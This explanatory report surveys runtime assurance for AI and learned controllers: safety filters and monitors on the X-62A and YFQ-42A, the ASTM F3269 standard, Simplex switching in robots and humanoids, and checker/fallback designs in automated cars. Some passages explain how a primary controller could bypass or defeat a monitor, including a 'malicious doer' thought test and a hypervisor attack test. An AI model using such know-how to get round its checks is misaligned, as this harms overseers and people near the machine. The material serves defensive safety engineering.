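Singletary and colleagues tested a blending filter on the X-62A with a human pilot, and they intend it for AI agents too. The filter handles some of what the trips leave to the safety pilot. In one test, the pilot flew toward a *geofence*, a virtual boundary, and the filter turned the aircraft parallel to it. The pilot then tried to roll toward the boundary for about 25 seconds, but the filter had almost complete control throughout and kept the aircraft out.

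The tests also revealed weaknesses. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The filter also began intervening relatively far from the altitude floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the filter did not prevent this because it had no airspeed constraint. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air.

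They had earlier tried the method on a small quadrotor drone, with a backup that slows the drone to a hover. In outdoor flights, again with a human flying, the filter brought the drone to a stop from over 100 kilometers per hour before it crossed a geofence.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) comes closer to the AI case. It places a filter around a neural network that flies a detailed model of the X-62A and has to avoid another aircraft. This was done only in simulation, so the public evidence on AI agents in real fighters concerns trips and safety pilots much more than mathematically derived filters.

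### Missiles and live targets

In late 2025, VISTA's agents moved on to evading missiles. Defense One (2026) reports the pilots received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile, and the AI took evasive action without their help. According to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), the project, Have Remy, covered over 100 test points and required maneuvers at the limits of VISTA's permitted range. Engineers again revised agents within hours.

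Have Remy also tested a different kind of monitor, which measures whether an agent behaves in flight as it did in simulation. This could reveal a problem before the aircraft comes near any limit. But an agent can behave differently and still be safe, or repeat a dangerous habit it learned in simulation, so this monitor can't replace the trips.

The next tests gave an agent real sensor data about a real aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. The agent tracked the target, a T-38 jet, with an infrared sensor, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). A sensor error could now lead the agent to fly toward the wrong place while staying within every limit on speed and g-force. The trips would not activate, so keeping the two aircraft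 apart would depend on some other protection, such as the pilots.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. They are uncrewed, so they have no safety pilot. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two models into production, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A. Their prototypes were the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) describes the software's two layers. *Flight autonomy* handles the basics of flying and includes the autopilot. *Mission autonomy*, the "AI pilot", chooses maneuvers to carry out a human's broad instructions and directs the flight software. Different companies supply the two layers. According to *The Loyal Wingman Arrives* (2026), a blog analysis, they connect through a standard,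 government-owned interface, so the Air Force can replace the mission software without modifying the aircraft.

This resembles the separation that let ACE change its agents quickly. In the 2024 interview, Shield AI argued that such a separation lets engineers certify the aircraft separately from the AI pilot. That works only if the flight software rejects or limits any dangerous command from the mission software.

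On the YFQ-42A, at least some of this protection is in the autopilot. General Atomics' president, David Alexander, says the autopilot limits the commands and adjusts those limits for speed, so the aircraft can turn hard without exceeding its g limit (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). This is closer to a safety filter than to VISTA's switch. These accounts don't cover what happens if the mission software fails completely, or whether a separate monitor can take over from it.

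### The loss of a YFQ-42A

On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) confirms that a safety review traced the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Flights resumed by May 21 with corrected software.

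The fault was therefore in the trusted layer, not in the AI pilot. An autopilot of this type uses a model of the aircraft to calculate which control movements will produce the desired motion. If the model assumes that a 5-ton aircraft weighs 4 tons, a command for 5 g will produce only 4 g. An error in the center of gravity can be worse, because its position affects how strongly the nose responds to the controls and whether the aircraft is stable. General Atomics' statement doesn't give the size or direction of the error.

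Checking the mission software more strictly would not have corrected this error. A monitor that used the same wrong weight could also have approved a maneuver that the aircraft could not complete. The switching proof depends on an accurate model and a working backup, and a fault like this can undermine both at once.

VISTA's trips had been in use for decades before the first AI agent came into use. Alexander told Trimble that the YFQ-42A's new autopilot had only about 43 flights, compared with nearly 700,000 for the company's standard autopilot.

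Before using the standard autopilot as the new one's backup in a fighter, engineers would have to verify it again, including its ability to recover from a steep bank at high speed. Its track record comes from long-endurance drones that don't maneuver hard. It would also need its own reliable source for the aircraft's weight and balance.

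## What does the ASTM F3269 standard require?

The US Air Force decides for itself whether an experimental controller may fly, but a civil manufacturer has to convince a regulator. ASTM F3269 describes how to build a runtime assurance system that could help a manufacturer do so. It is published by ASTM International, a private body whose committees write voluntary technical standards. F3269 is a *standard practice*, a set of instructions for carrying out a task. It uses "shall" for what a designer must do to comply, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. The standard gains legal weight only if a regulator accepts it as a *means of compliance*, a way to show that a design meets a safety rule.

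### Why the usual route fails

Testing can't find every error in complex software, so aviation regulators judge software largely by how engineers developed it. Under DO-178C, the usual software standard, engineers write requirements, trace the code back to them and keep evidence of their checks. The *design assurance level* determines how rigorous this work must be. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, explain how the levels follow from the worst effect of a failure. For drones, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines those effects in EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2025):

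| Level | Worst effect | Meaning for a drone |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | One or more deaths expected |
| B | Hazardous | Loss of the drone without expected deaths, or a large loss of safety margin |
| C | Major | A significant loss of safety margin |
| D | Minor | A slight loss of safety margin |

A neural network fits this process badly because its behavior comes from training data, and engineers cannot trace any one of its millions of parameters to a requirement. An off-the-shelf product, such as a car part, may have years of good service, but its supplier may not release the source code or have the development records required in aviation. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative or supplement to this process.

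### From drones to aircraft systems

The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only the flight behavior of drones. It dealt with software whose behavior is hard to predict, and the monitor it described tracked the state of the aircraft.

The 2021 edition covers any hardware or software function that has not gone through accepted design assurance. It also lets the monitor watch that function's output directly. It adds rules for using several monitors together and a method for working out where the protection applies. It is also meant to let engineers upgrade the unverified function after certification with few changes to the approval.

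The new title refers to "aircraft systems" in general, but the committee wrote the standard with drones in mind. It only "may be applicable" to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. ASTM still listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026, and there is no public sign of a newer edition being balloted.

### The five parts

F3269 divides the job of the switching logic among three components:

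| Part in F3269 | Role | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Primary controller | None on how engineers develop it |
| Input manager | Checks data for the other parts | Reject or mark bad data; report accuracy and delay |
| Safety monitor | Decides who is in control | Detect that the aircraft will leave its safe state; select exactly one source |
| RTA switch | Connects the selected source | Obey only the monitor; pass on exactly one output |
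| Recovery function | Backup controller | Use only trusted data; be ready when selected; keep the output within its bounds |

The input manager has two tasks. *Data conditioning* catches values that are invalid in themselves, such as a compass heading of 500 degrees. *Dynamic consistency checking* compares independent measurements using a model of how they should relate. For example, if the barometer shows a climb of 5 meters per second for ten seconds, the GPS altitude should rise by about 50 meters.

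The drafters debated whether the primary controller's output should also pass through these checks. In the final version, the monitor receives a checked copy, while the switch receives the output directly. The checks therefore must not alter the copy in ways that hide dangerous behavior from the monitor.

If several monitors disagree, an *arbitrator* chooses among their recommendations. If there are several recovery functions, the monitor needs a priority scheme, such as choosing the one with the least risky outcome. A person can fill either controller's role. The standard's first appendix uses automatic ground collision avoidance as its example, with the pilot as the complex function.

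Safety filters, which correct or blend commands, fit this design less well than switches do, because the switch must pass on the output of one selected function. A designer who wants to use a filter would probably have to treat the corrected command as the output of a recovery function.

### Boundaries and delays

A designer has to define two limits. The system must never cross the *predefined bounds*, and crossing them counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system. The *trigger threshold* lies inside those bounds, and the monitor acts when the system reaches it. F3269 calls the space between the two the "recovery region", which is easy to confuse with the recoverable region. The threshold works only if the aircraft is still in the recoverable region when the backup takes effect.

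Designers must therefore account for every delay between a sensor reading and the end of the recovery. ASTM's marked comparison of the two editions shows how the 2017 text divided up this time. Suppose a drone flies toward a virtual fence at 20 meters per second:

1. The sensors and input manager take 0.1 seconds.
2. The monitor and switch take 0.05 seconds.
3. The recovery function takes 0.15 seconds to start moving the aircraft.
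4. The drone then brakes at 4 meters per second squared, which takes 5 seconds.

The drone covers 6 meters during the first three steps and 50 meters while braking, so the threshold must be at least 56 meters from the fence, plus a margin for wind and measurement errors.

The standard also requires designers to prevent harmful jolts during a switch and to detect and handle failures of the runtime assurance components. It recommends, but does not require, preventing chatter and setting an acceptable false alarm rate, and it gives no figure for that rate.

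### Where the protection applies

A threshold is useful only in conditions where the monitor and the backup both work. Let $D_{M_j}$ be the conditions in which engineers have shown that monitor $j$ can detect misbehavior, and $D_{RF_i}$ those in which they have shown that recovery function $i$ can keep the aircraft safe. The *coverage* of the system is

$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big).$$

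Suppose a delivery drone is meant to fly up to 120 meters high in winds up to 15 meters per second. One recovery function lands it under control, but only in winds up to 10 meters per second. The other releases a parachute, which needs at least 40 meters of height. If the monitors work everywhere, the drone is unprotected only below 40 meters in winds above 10 meters per second. It would have to climb through those first 40 meters unprotected, so it can't take off in winds that strong, even though the parachute would protect it higher up.

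The designer must keep the system within the conditions that its monitors and recovery functions cover. Where there is a gap, the drafters say the designer can either develop another monitor or recovery function or forbid flight in those conditions.

The formula alone can overstate coverage. It counts a condition as covered if any monitor and any recovery function work there, even if they don't work as a pair. For example, a monitor that gives two seconds of warning can't protect an aircraft whose only recovery needs three seconds. The separate timing requirement is needed to rule out such mismatches.

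### How a safety assessment sets the assurance level

*ASTM F3269*, a 2021 paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the standard's drafting group, gives the basic rule that if the complex controller's function requires level A, every component that bounds it needs level A too.

One of the standard's appendices describes an autopilot for small aircraft that uses machine learning and continues to learn in flight. If it attempts an unsafe maneuver, a recovery function takes over. The pilot is a second backup and can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. An assessment might proceed as follows, with classifications chosen here for illustration:

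1. Engineers ask what the autopilot could do without protection. Suppose it could put the aircraft into a dive too late for the pilot to recover. That effect is catastrophic, so the function requires level A.
2. They develop the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function to level A. The learned autopilot itself does not have to meet that level.
3. They ask what harm the protection could do. An unnecessary maneuver just above the runway might also be catastrophic.

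If the autopilot could move the controls only weakly, so that a pilot always had time to correct it, the worst effect might be classified as major, and Level C would be enough. But engineers can't just assume that a person will respond in time. For higher-risk drones, EASA lets applicants rely on the remote crew only if the crew can detect the problem, has time to act and doesn't need exceptional skill.

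Another appendix shows why the third step matters. The German Aerospace Center's ALAADy project studied a cargo drone for flights over unpopulated areas, with a runtime assurance system that ends the flight if the drone crosses a virtual fence. Under EASA's rules for higher-risk drones, accidentally triggering such a system inside the approved area counts as catastrophic. A backup can therefore need a high assurance level because of the harm it could cause if triggered by mistake.

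### What the applicant has to work out

F3269 requires a correct boundary but doesn't prescribe how to compute it or prove it correct. An applicant could use ellipsoids, reachable sets or barrier certificates, and could base part of the argument on the machine-checked framework in NASA's *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. The applicant also chooses the safety margins, the recovery maneuvers and the system to protect, which could be a whole aircraft or only its engine.

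The standard sets no minimum number of tests or required success rate. Designers turn its general requirements into specific ones for their aircraft, then verify those using "acceptable engineering practices". Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the group that wrote the standard deliberately avoided prescribing implementations. This lets one standard cover very different aircraft, but two applicants could both claim compliance with evidence of very different strength.

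Torens and colleagues tested this flexibility on a detect-and-avoid system, which warns of nearby aircraft and suggests how to avoid them. It uses ADS-B, the radio signals in which aircraft report their positions. An attacker can fake these signals, so the monitor compares them with readings from an onboard sensor. The two must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in distance and 200 feet in altitude, among other conditions. If they don't, the system restricts its advice, for example by suggesting only vertical maneuvers.

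This design has no separate recovery function, although F3269 requires designers to develop one. Torens and colleagues acknowledge the departure and argue that the design suits functions that can fail safely by doing less.

They also generated the monitor's code automatically from a formal specification, with comments linking each part of the code to the line it implements. This makes the tracing that DO-178C requires much easier, but somebody still has to check the specification. In the printed example, one comparison is reversed. The bearing error must not exceed 0.8 degrees for distant aircraft, but the monitor as written would raise the alarm when the error is below that limit. Tracing the code to the specification would not reveal the mistake, because the code would reproduce it.

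### Does the primary controller still need assurance?

Nagarajan and colleagues stress that runtime assurance makes the operation safe but does not certify the complex controller. They see this as its main benefit, since manufacturers could use and revise functions that regulators would otherwise reject as too costly or difficult to certify.

NASA researchers disagree about how far this relieves the manufacturer. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) offers preliminary guidelines to inform regulators and standards bodies. Brat and Pai found that most of their recommendations agree with F3269, but they argue that using runtime assurance does not remove the duty to assure the primary controller, which serves as an additional layer of defense. F3269 advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a poor primary controller. Brat and Pai argue that engineers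 need assurance objectives to tell whether the primary is poor.

A rough calculation supports part of their position. Suppose the recovery fails once in 10,000 takeovers, and catastrophic failures must stay below one in a billion flight hours. The primary can then require a takeover at most once in 100,000 hours. A manufacturer can't claim that without evidence of how often the primary requires one, though getting this evidence may take much less than full DO-178C development.

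Brat and Pai are also stricter about shared failures, recommending that conditions that disable the primary must not disable the monitor or the backup. F3269 recommends separating the parts but does not directly require this independence in any of its numbered requirements, so the wider safety assessment has to establish it. Brat and Pai add that runtime assurance leaves some assurance problems unsolved for machine learning, citing *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023). Fenn and colleagues observe that aviation literature gives engineers relatively little guidance on how a system's architecture affects the safety requirements of its parts.

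### Do regulators accept it?

In 2017 the drafters expected F3269 to become an accepted means of compliance for drones. In the 2021 edition they expressed only a more general hope that the standard would help regulators accept complex functions.

The FAA does not appear to have published a notice accepting F3269, although its staff helped write the standard. It sometimes publishes such notices for ASTM standards, as in *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2022), which accepted a drone identification standard with some additions. The agency is still interested in runtime assurance. With NASA, it sought the research behind *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, which applied the approach to the flight and engine controls of a hypothetical electric aircraft. An FAA briefing (2024) also lists runtime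 assurance under the agency's work on safety for AI.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap, however, states that aviation still lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI, according to *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance says UAS could help shape* (Unmanned Airspace). Urban Air Mobility News reports that the FAA planned to participate directly in projects that use AI and to ask applicants to disclose this early. Applicants therefore can't expect approval just by following F3269.

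In Europe, EASA's *Formulation of means of compliance to Special Condition Light UAS* lists the standards the agency recognizes for verifying drone designs, and F3269 is not among them. The 2025 document for higher-risk drones doesn't refer to F3269 either. That document also excludes machine learning, and in it EASA advises applicants who want to use machine learning to contact the agency early. Applicants for design verification may propose their own means of compliance, but EASA has to agree to them.

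EASA is developing broader rules for AI in aviation. It published its first proposal in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

None of these documents includes an example of an approved aircraft that relied on F3269. The standard's best-known example, the F-16's ground collision system, entered service three years before the first edition, so its success doesn't show that following the standard leads to approval.

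## How is runtime assurance built into robot software?

The five parts in ASTM F3269 surround one unverified function, but a robot usually has several. One program uses camera images or laser scans to work out what is around the robot, another plans a route, and a third turns the route into motor commands. Any of them may be a neural network or a downloaded library that nobody on the project has verified.

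Many developers connect these programs through the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software that carries messages between them. Each program, or *node*, publishes its results on named channels called *topics*, and other nodes subscribe to the topics they need. The nodes run at different rates. A mission planner may make five decisions a second while the motor controller makes 20.

Engineers could use a single backup and a single switch for the whole robot, but they would have to find a recoverable region for all the programs together. Giving each untrusted program its own backup makes each proof smaller. However, the programs depend on one another, so guarantees that hold for each program alone may fail when the programs run together.

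### SOTER: a backup for each untrusted program

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, introduced a programming language for building robots from protected modules. The programmer declares a primary controller, a backup, a decision period $\Delta$, a safe set $S$ and a smaller set $S_{in}$ inside it. The compiler then writes the switching logic, which applies two rules:

- the backup takes over if $\mathrm{Reach}_{\le 2\Delta}(x) \not\subseteq S$, meaning that some command could take the machine out of $S$ within two periods;
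- the primary resumes once the state is in $S_{in}$.

The logic looks two periods ahead because the backup is a separate program with its own schedule. If the check succeeds at one decision and fails at the next, the machine is still certain to stay in $S$ for one more period, and the backup runs at least once in that time. Looking two periods ahead also makes the backup take over earlier. For the earlier car approaching a wall at 20 meters per second, with a decision every 0.1 seconds, the takeover point moves from 43.2 to 46.5 meters from the wall.

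A module has to meet these conditions:

1. The switching logic runs every $\Delta$, both controllers run at least that often, and both publish on the same topics.
2. Under the backup, a machine that starts in $S$ never leaves it.
3. From any state in $S$, the backup eventually brings the machine into $S_{in}$ and keeps it there for at least $\Delta$.
4. From any state in $S_{in}$, no command can take the machine out of $S$ within $2\Delta$.

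Condition 2 means $S$ has to be a recoverable region. The safety proof doesn't need condition 3, which only ensures that the primary controller gets control back. Engineers have to use other tools to establish the conditions on reachable sets.

Modules can run together if they share no nodes and never publish on the same topic. All their guarantees then hold at the same time, because each module's proof allows for any behavior by the rest of the software.

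Desai and colleagues built a surveillance drone from three such modules. One ensured that planned routes avoided obstacles, even after the team inserted bugs into the route planner. Another kept the drone clear of obstacles while it followed the route. The third landed the drone before its battery ran out. For example, if landing uses at most 10% of the charge and the drone can use at most 2% in two periods, the landing module takes over when the charge falls below 12%.

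On a short course, the drone took 10 seconds using only the unverified motion controller, which could cause collisions, and 24 seconds using only the backup. It took 14 seconds when it could switch between the two.

The team then simulated 104 hours of flight over about 1,500 kilometers. The primary controllers were in control more than 96% of the time, and Desai and colleagues counted 109 takeovers that avoided a possible failure. But the drone crashed 34 times, each time because the backup program did not run in time after the logic had switched correctly. If the 109 takeovers exclude the crashes, as the description suggests, about one takeover in four failed. The proof assumes that programs run on schedule, which the ordinary operating system in these tests could not ensure.

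The team also simplified the drone's task. The obstacles were fixed and known in advance, there was no wind, and the team trusted the programs that estimated the drone's position and speed. A robot that relies on a neural network to find obstacles would need some other protection against perception errors.

Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020), in *SOTER on ROS*, adapted the framework so that engineers could reuse most of the software on different robots. In one simulation, two wheeled robots visited random points on a grid. Each had three monitors with different backups:

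- to prevent a collision, one robot waits for the other;
- to stay inside the boundary, the robot skips to its next destination;
- to avoid running out of power, the robot drives to its charger.

These backups all control the same wheels, so the rule about separate outputs doesn't determine which one acts when several monitors raise an alarm. Shivakumar and colleagues set the priorities by hand, with collisions first, the boundary second and the battery last. This order may be sensible, but a robot that keeps waiting for others could run out of power.

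### When one takeover requires another

Some guarantees need several backups to act together. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues describe a rover that must never run out of power and has no map. Its mission planner chooses targets, and its navigation program drives the rover to them. When the battery gets low, the planner's backup sends the rover to the last charging station it passed. But the navigation program's primary controller might take a long detour and drain the battery before the rover gets there.

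The solution is to give each component a *contract*, which sets out what the component assumes about the others and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The planner guarantees that the rover always has enough energy to return to the station, assuming that the return trip takes little more energy than the trip out. Only navigation's backup, which retraces the recorded route, can guarantee that. So when the planner switches to its backup, a signal makes navigation switch to its own backup too. Phan and colleagues call this *coordinated switching*.

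The contract also provides the takeover point. The rover turns back when its battery level $B$ satisfies

$$B \le E_{next} + E_{back} + E_{turn} + (1+\varepsilon)E_{out}.$$

- $E_{next}$ is the most energy the rover could use before the planner's next decision.
- $E_{back}$ is the energy needed to undo that movement.
- $E_{turn}$ is the energy needed to turn around.
- $E_{out}$ is the energy used since the last station, and $\varepsilon$ allows for the return trip taking slightly more.

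In the team's simulation, the first three terms add up to about 5.6 units of a 100-unit battery, and $\varepsilon$ is zero. A rover that has used 20 units since the last station must therefore turn back when about 25.6 units remain. In one run, the rover switched to its backup at 29.07 units and reached the station with 0.07 left. Phan and colleagues take this as a sign that the rule is not too cautious. But with $\varepsilon = 0$ the rule leaves little room for error, and slightly more wheel slip could leave a real rover stranded.

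Contracts let engineers derive each switching rule without knowing how the other components work. Without contracts, they would have to analyze every combination of primary and backup controllers, which means 32 combinations for five switches and 1,024 for ten. Desai and colleagues left coordinated switching to future work, so a SOTER module whose backup needs help from another module requires additional design. The rover's proof rests on strong assumptions, including that the rover can stop instantly, and the team tested the rover only in simulation.

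### Separating the network from the motors

Runtime assurance cannot protect a robot if the primary controller can bypass the switch. Neural networks usually run on Linux with large software libraries, which give attackers many openings and make response times hard to predict. Running the trusted programs on a separate computer would help, but it would add weight, cost and power use.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, instead divide one computer with a *hypervisor*, a program that runs beneath the operating systems and isolates them from each other. The neural network runs in a "rich" domain, while the monitor and backup run in a "safe" domain, which alone can control the motors. The network can only send its proposed commands through shared memory.

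The first test machine was a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm. The safe domain ran a real-time operating system on one processor core, leaving three cores for Linux and the network. The backup takes over when the state leaves an ellipsoid or when the network's commands stop arriving on time. It returns control when $x^{T}Px$, which equals 1 on the ellipsoid's edge, falls below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the backup took over, steadied it and returned control to the network.

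The controller runs every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 exchanges with the network took 3.98 milliseconds. To save computing time, the monitor checks the current state instead of predicting the next one, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction. They argue that the ellipsoid is conservative enough to make up for this. When they sampled its edge in simulation, varying the parameters by 5%, they found no unrecoverable states. These simulations are reasonable evidence for the pendulum, but they don't provide a guarantee.

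The second machine was a four-wheeled rover driving along a 20-meter corridor. Its trusted monitor used laser distance measurements to define three zones around obstacles. The backup limited the speed to 1.5 meters per second in the outer zone and 1 meter per second in the middle zone. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the zones' speed limits slowed the rover near walls, and it finished the course without an emergency stop.

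The attack changed only a speed multiplier that the team had built in, so it did not test whether an intruder could break through the hypervisor. The rover's safe domain ran a reduced version of Linux with ROS 2, which is a lot of software to trust. The team set the zones by experiment and kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in the narrow corridor. Three members of the team have financial interests in the company that makes the hypervisor.

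### Choosing among several backups

A single backup can keep control for a long time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) reports a dwell time of 12.45 seconds for one design on a Clearpath Husky robot. Jäger and colleagues try to shorten these periods by using several backups and adapting the recoverable region to the path ahead.

Their robot must stay within 1 meter of a planned path. Before operation, the engineers divide the possible path curvatures into ranges and compute a recoverable region $R_k$ for each range $k$. This takes about 100 minutes for each backup. During operation, the robot estimates which ranges it may meet while recovering and uses only the states that all of them share:

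$$R_{now} = \bigcap_{k \in I} R_k.$$

Here $I$ is the set of those ranges. On a nearly straight path, the sharp-bend regions drop out and $R_{now}$ gets larger. This depends on estimating the curvature correctly. The robot estimates it by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path, and fitting over too long a stretch can miss a sharp bend.

The primary keeps control as long as at least one backup could recover the robot. During a recovery, the logic can switch to a faster backup if the robot has entered that backup's region. The team used two settings of one path-following controller as backups, a slower one with a larger region and a faster one with a smaller region.

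The engineers tested the design by injecting faults that reversed the primary's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs with an exact model, predicting one control cycle ahead kept the robot within the limit every time. When the primary lost control, the robot was on average 0.44 meters off the path with both backups available and 0.41 meters off with the slower backup alone, a gain of only about 8%.

The real robot behaved very differently. These are its largest deviations from three circular paths:

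| Prediction | Slower backup only | Faster backup only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 10 cycles (0.5 s) | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The model used for the proof left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors. Predicting further ahead compensated for these effects by making the logic switch earlier, but the engineers found by trial how far ahead to predict. With a ten-cycle prediction, each backup alone kept the robot within the limit, but the combination let it exceed the limit in 3 of 43 takeovers. These failures happened when the logic switched directly to the faster backup. Adding backups can therefore increase risk as well as freedom if the model is wrong.

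The team then used a 12-cycle prediction to protect a neural network that had learned from a human driver. In three runs on an urban course, the backups took over about once per run, for roughly a second each time, and the robot stayed within 0.42 meters of the path. The network drove well, so this was a much easier test than the ones with injected faults.

### Robots that fall when switched off

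A fixed industrial arm has a simple safe state. When someone presses the emergency stop, switches cut the power and the arm comes to rest. A walking humanoid would fall over if its power were cut, possibly onto somebody. Its safe state is standing still and balanced, which requires power, working sensors and a controller that keeps correcting its posture.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) calls this problem the *fail-passive gap*. In a conventional emergency stop from Siemens, the two switches that cut the power have a calculated dangerous failure rate of about 1.5 per billion hours. A humanoid must rely on balancing software instead, and nobody has established a comparable failure rate for it.

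Stopping a walking robot can also make it fall. A robot with one foot in the air may have to finish its step before it can stand still, and braking too hard can tip it over. In tests on a Unitree G1 humanoid, researchers cut the wireless safety connection in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. With only twelve trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level.

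Stopping time also determines how far away people must be. Ding and colleagues estimate that the robot takes up to about 1.1 seconds to stop after a person crosses a light beam at the edge of the work area. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 meters per second, the person covers almost 1.8 meters in that time, and the robot may also be walking toward them.

The recoverable region of a humanoid is too complex to compute exactly, so Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, estimate it with a neural network. They record states while the robot does its task, simulate an emergency stop from each one, and train the network to predict which stops succeed. They then run more simulations, concentrating on states like those the network got wrong. The trained network serves as a monitor that can trigger an emergency stop before the robot reaches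 a state from which stopping would fail.

At its most cautious setting in simulation, the monitor detected 99.4% of the states from which a stop would fail, but it also rejected 38% of those from which a stop would succeed. On states recorded from a real G1, with the stops still simulated, it detected 94.1% of the bad states and rejected 30% of the good ones. Sun and colleagues argue that detecting over 99% satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, an industrial safety level. That is too optimistic given the lower detection rate on the real robot's states. A paper by Ding and several of the same researchers states that a learned monitor cannot by itself support certification.

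Unlike in the usual Simplex design, the monitor in these designs is learned too, and often so is the backup. Learned walking controllers seldom have formal safety guarantees, according to *SafeMind* (2026), a paper on four-legged robots. Engineers can test a learned backup in many simulations, but they cannot treat its recoverable region as proven.

Sometimes no upright stop is possible, for example when the robot is running or has both feet off the ground. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to attempt a stop or make a controlled fall. It stopped a simulated G1 from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states and failed from the other 6,500 or so. A controlled fall may do less damage than a failed attempt to stay upright, but it endangers anyone standing where the robot lands.

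## How do automated cars use checkers and fallback paths?

An automated car plans a new path through traffic several times a second, using software too complex to verify. Many designs therefore divide the job between a *doer*, which proposes each path, and a *checker*, an independent and more trusted component that accepts or rejects it. The doer corresponds to the primary controller in a Simplex design, and the checker to the switching logic.

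### Why the checker carries the safety burden

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) proposed separating a car's most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions. Engineers can then apply existing methods for safety-critical software to the safety functions.

The separation helps because checking a path is easier than choosing one. The doer has to find a good path among thousands, while the checker only has to test whether one path stays on the road, clear of obstacles and within the limits of the brakes and tires.

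As with any primary controller, the doer's mistakes are harmless only if it cannot bypass the checker. Suppose a car refuses to enter a narrow alley because its checker requires a wide margin. If designers let the doer overrule the checker there, a faulty doer could overrule it anywhere, and they would have to verify the doer after all. Relying on the doer to report its own failures is also risky, because a timer may keep sending an "all is well" signal after the planning software has crashed.

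Engineers can test a design by supposing that the doer is malicious and has full knowledge of how the car works. If it could cause a crash despite the checker, the doer is still safety-critical. For example, if the checker tests only for collisions with stationary objects, the doer must handle red lights and cross traffic safely. Adding those checks, or reducing the checker's margins so the car can enter a narrow alley, makes the checker more complex.

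### One path from proposal to fallback

Suppose a car is traveling at 15 meters per second (54 kilometers per hour) and plans ten times a second. A fallen motorcycle lies in its lane, and the doer's neural network has missed it. The fallback is to brake at 5 meters per second squared, which stops the car in 22.5 meters.

1. **Proposal.** With the motorcycle 23.5 meters away, the doer proposes to continue at the same speed.
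2. **Check.** The checker's own sensor has detected the motorcycle. Following the proposal for one more cycle would leave 22 meters, too little to stop.
3. **Rejection.** The checker blocks the proposal, so it never reaches the steering or brakes.
4. **Fallback.** The car brakes in its lane and stops three seconds later, 1 meter short of the motorcycle.

Without the last step, the car would receive no further commands after the rejection and would roll on, hitting the motorcycle in about 1.6 seconds. A car at speed can't simply shut down, because it still has to brake and may have to steer around a bend while braking. In *Safety Architectures for Self-Driving Cars*, Steiner therefore requires self-driving cars to be *fail-operational*, meaning able to keep operating after a fault. The fallback can't depend on the part that failed, and its final stop has to satisfy the rules on minimal-risk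 maneuvers.

*SafetyNet* (2021) measured the effect of adding a fallback layer to a learned planner. In simulation, collisions fell by 95% and close calls by 40%, but cases of overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. The layer's most common reasons for rejecting a path included leaving the drivable surface, hitting another road user's predicted position and requiring more abrupt steering than the car could manage.

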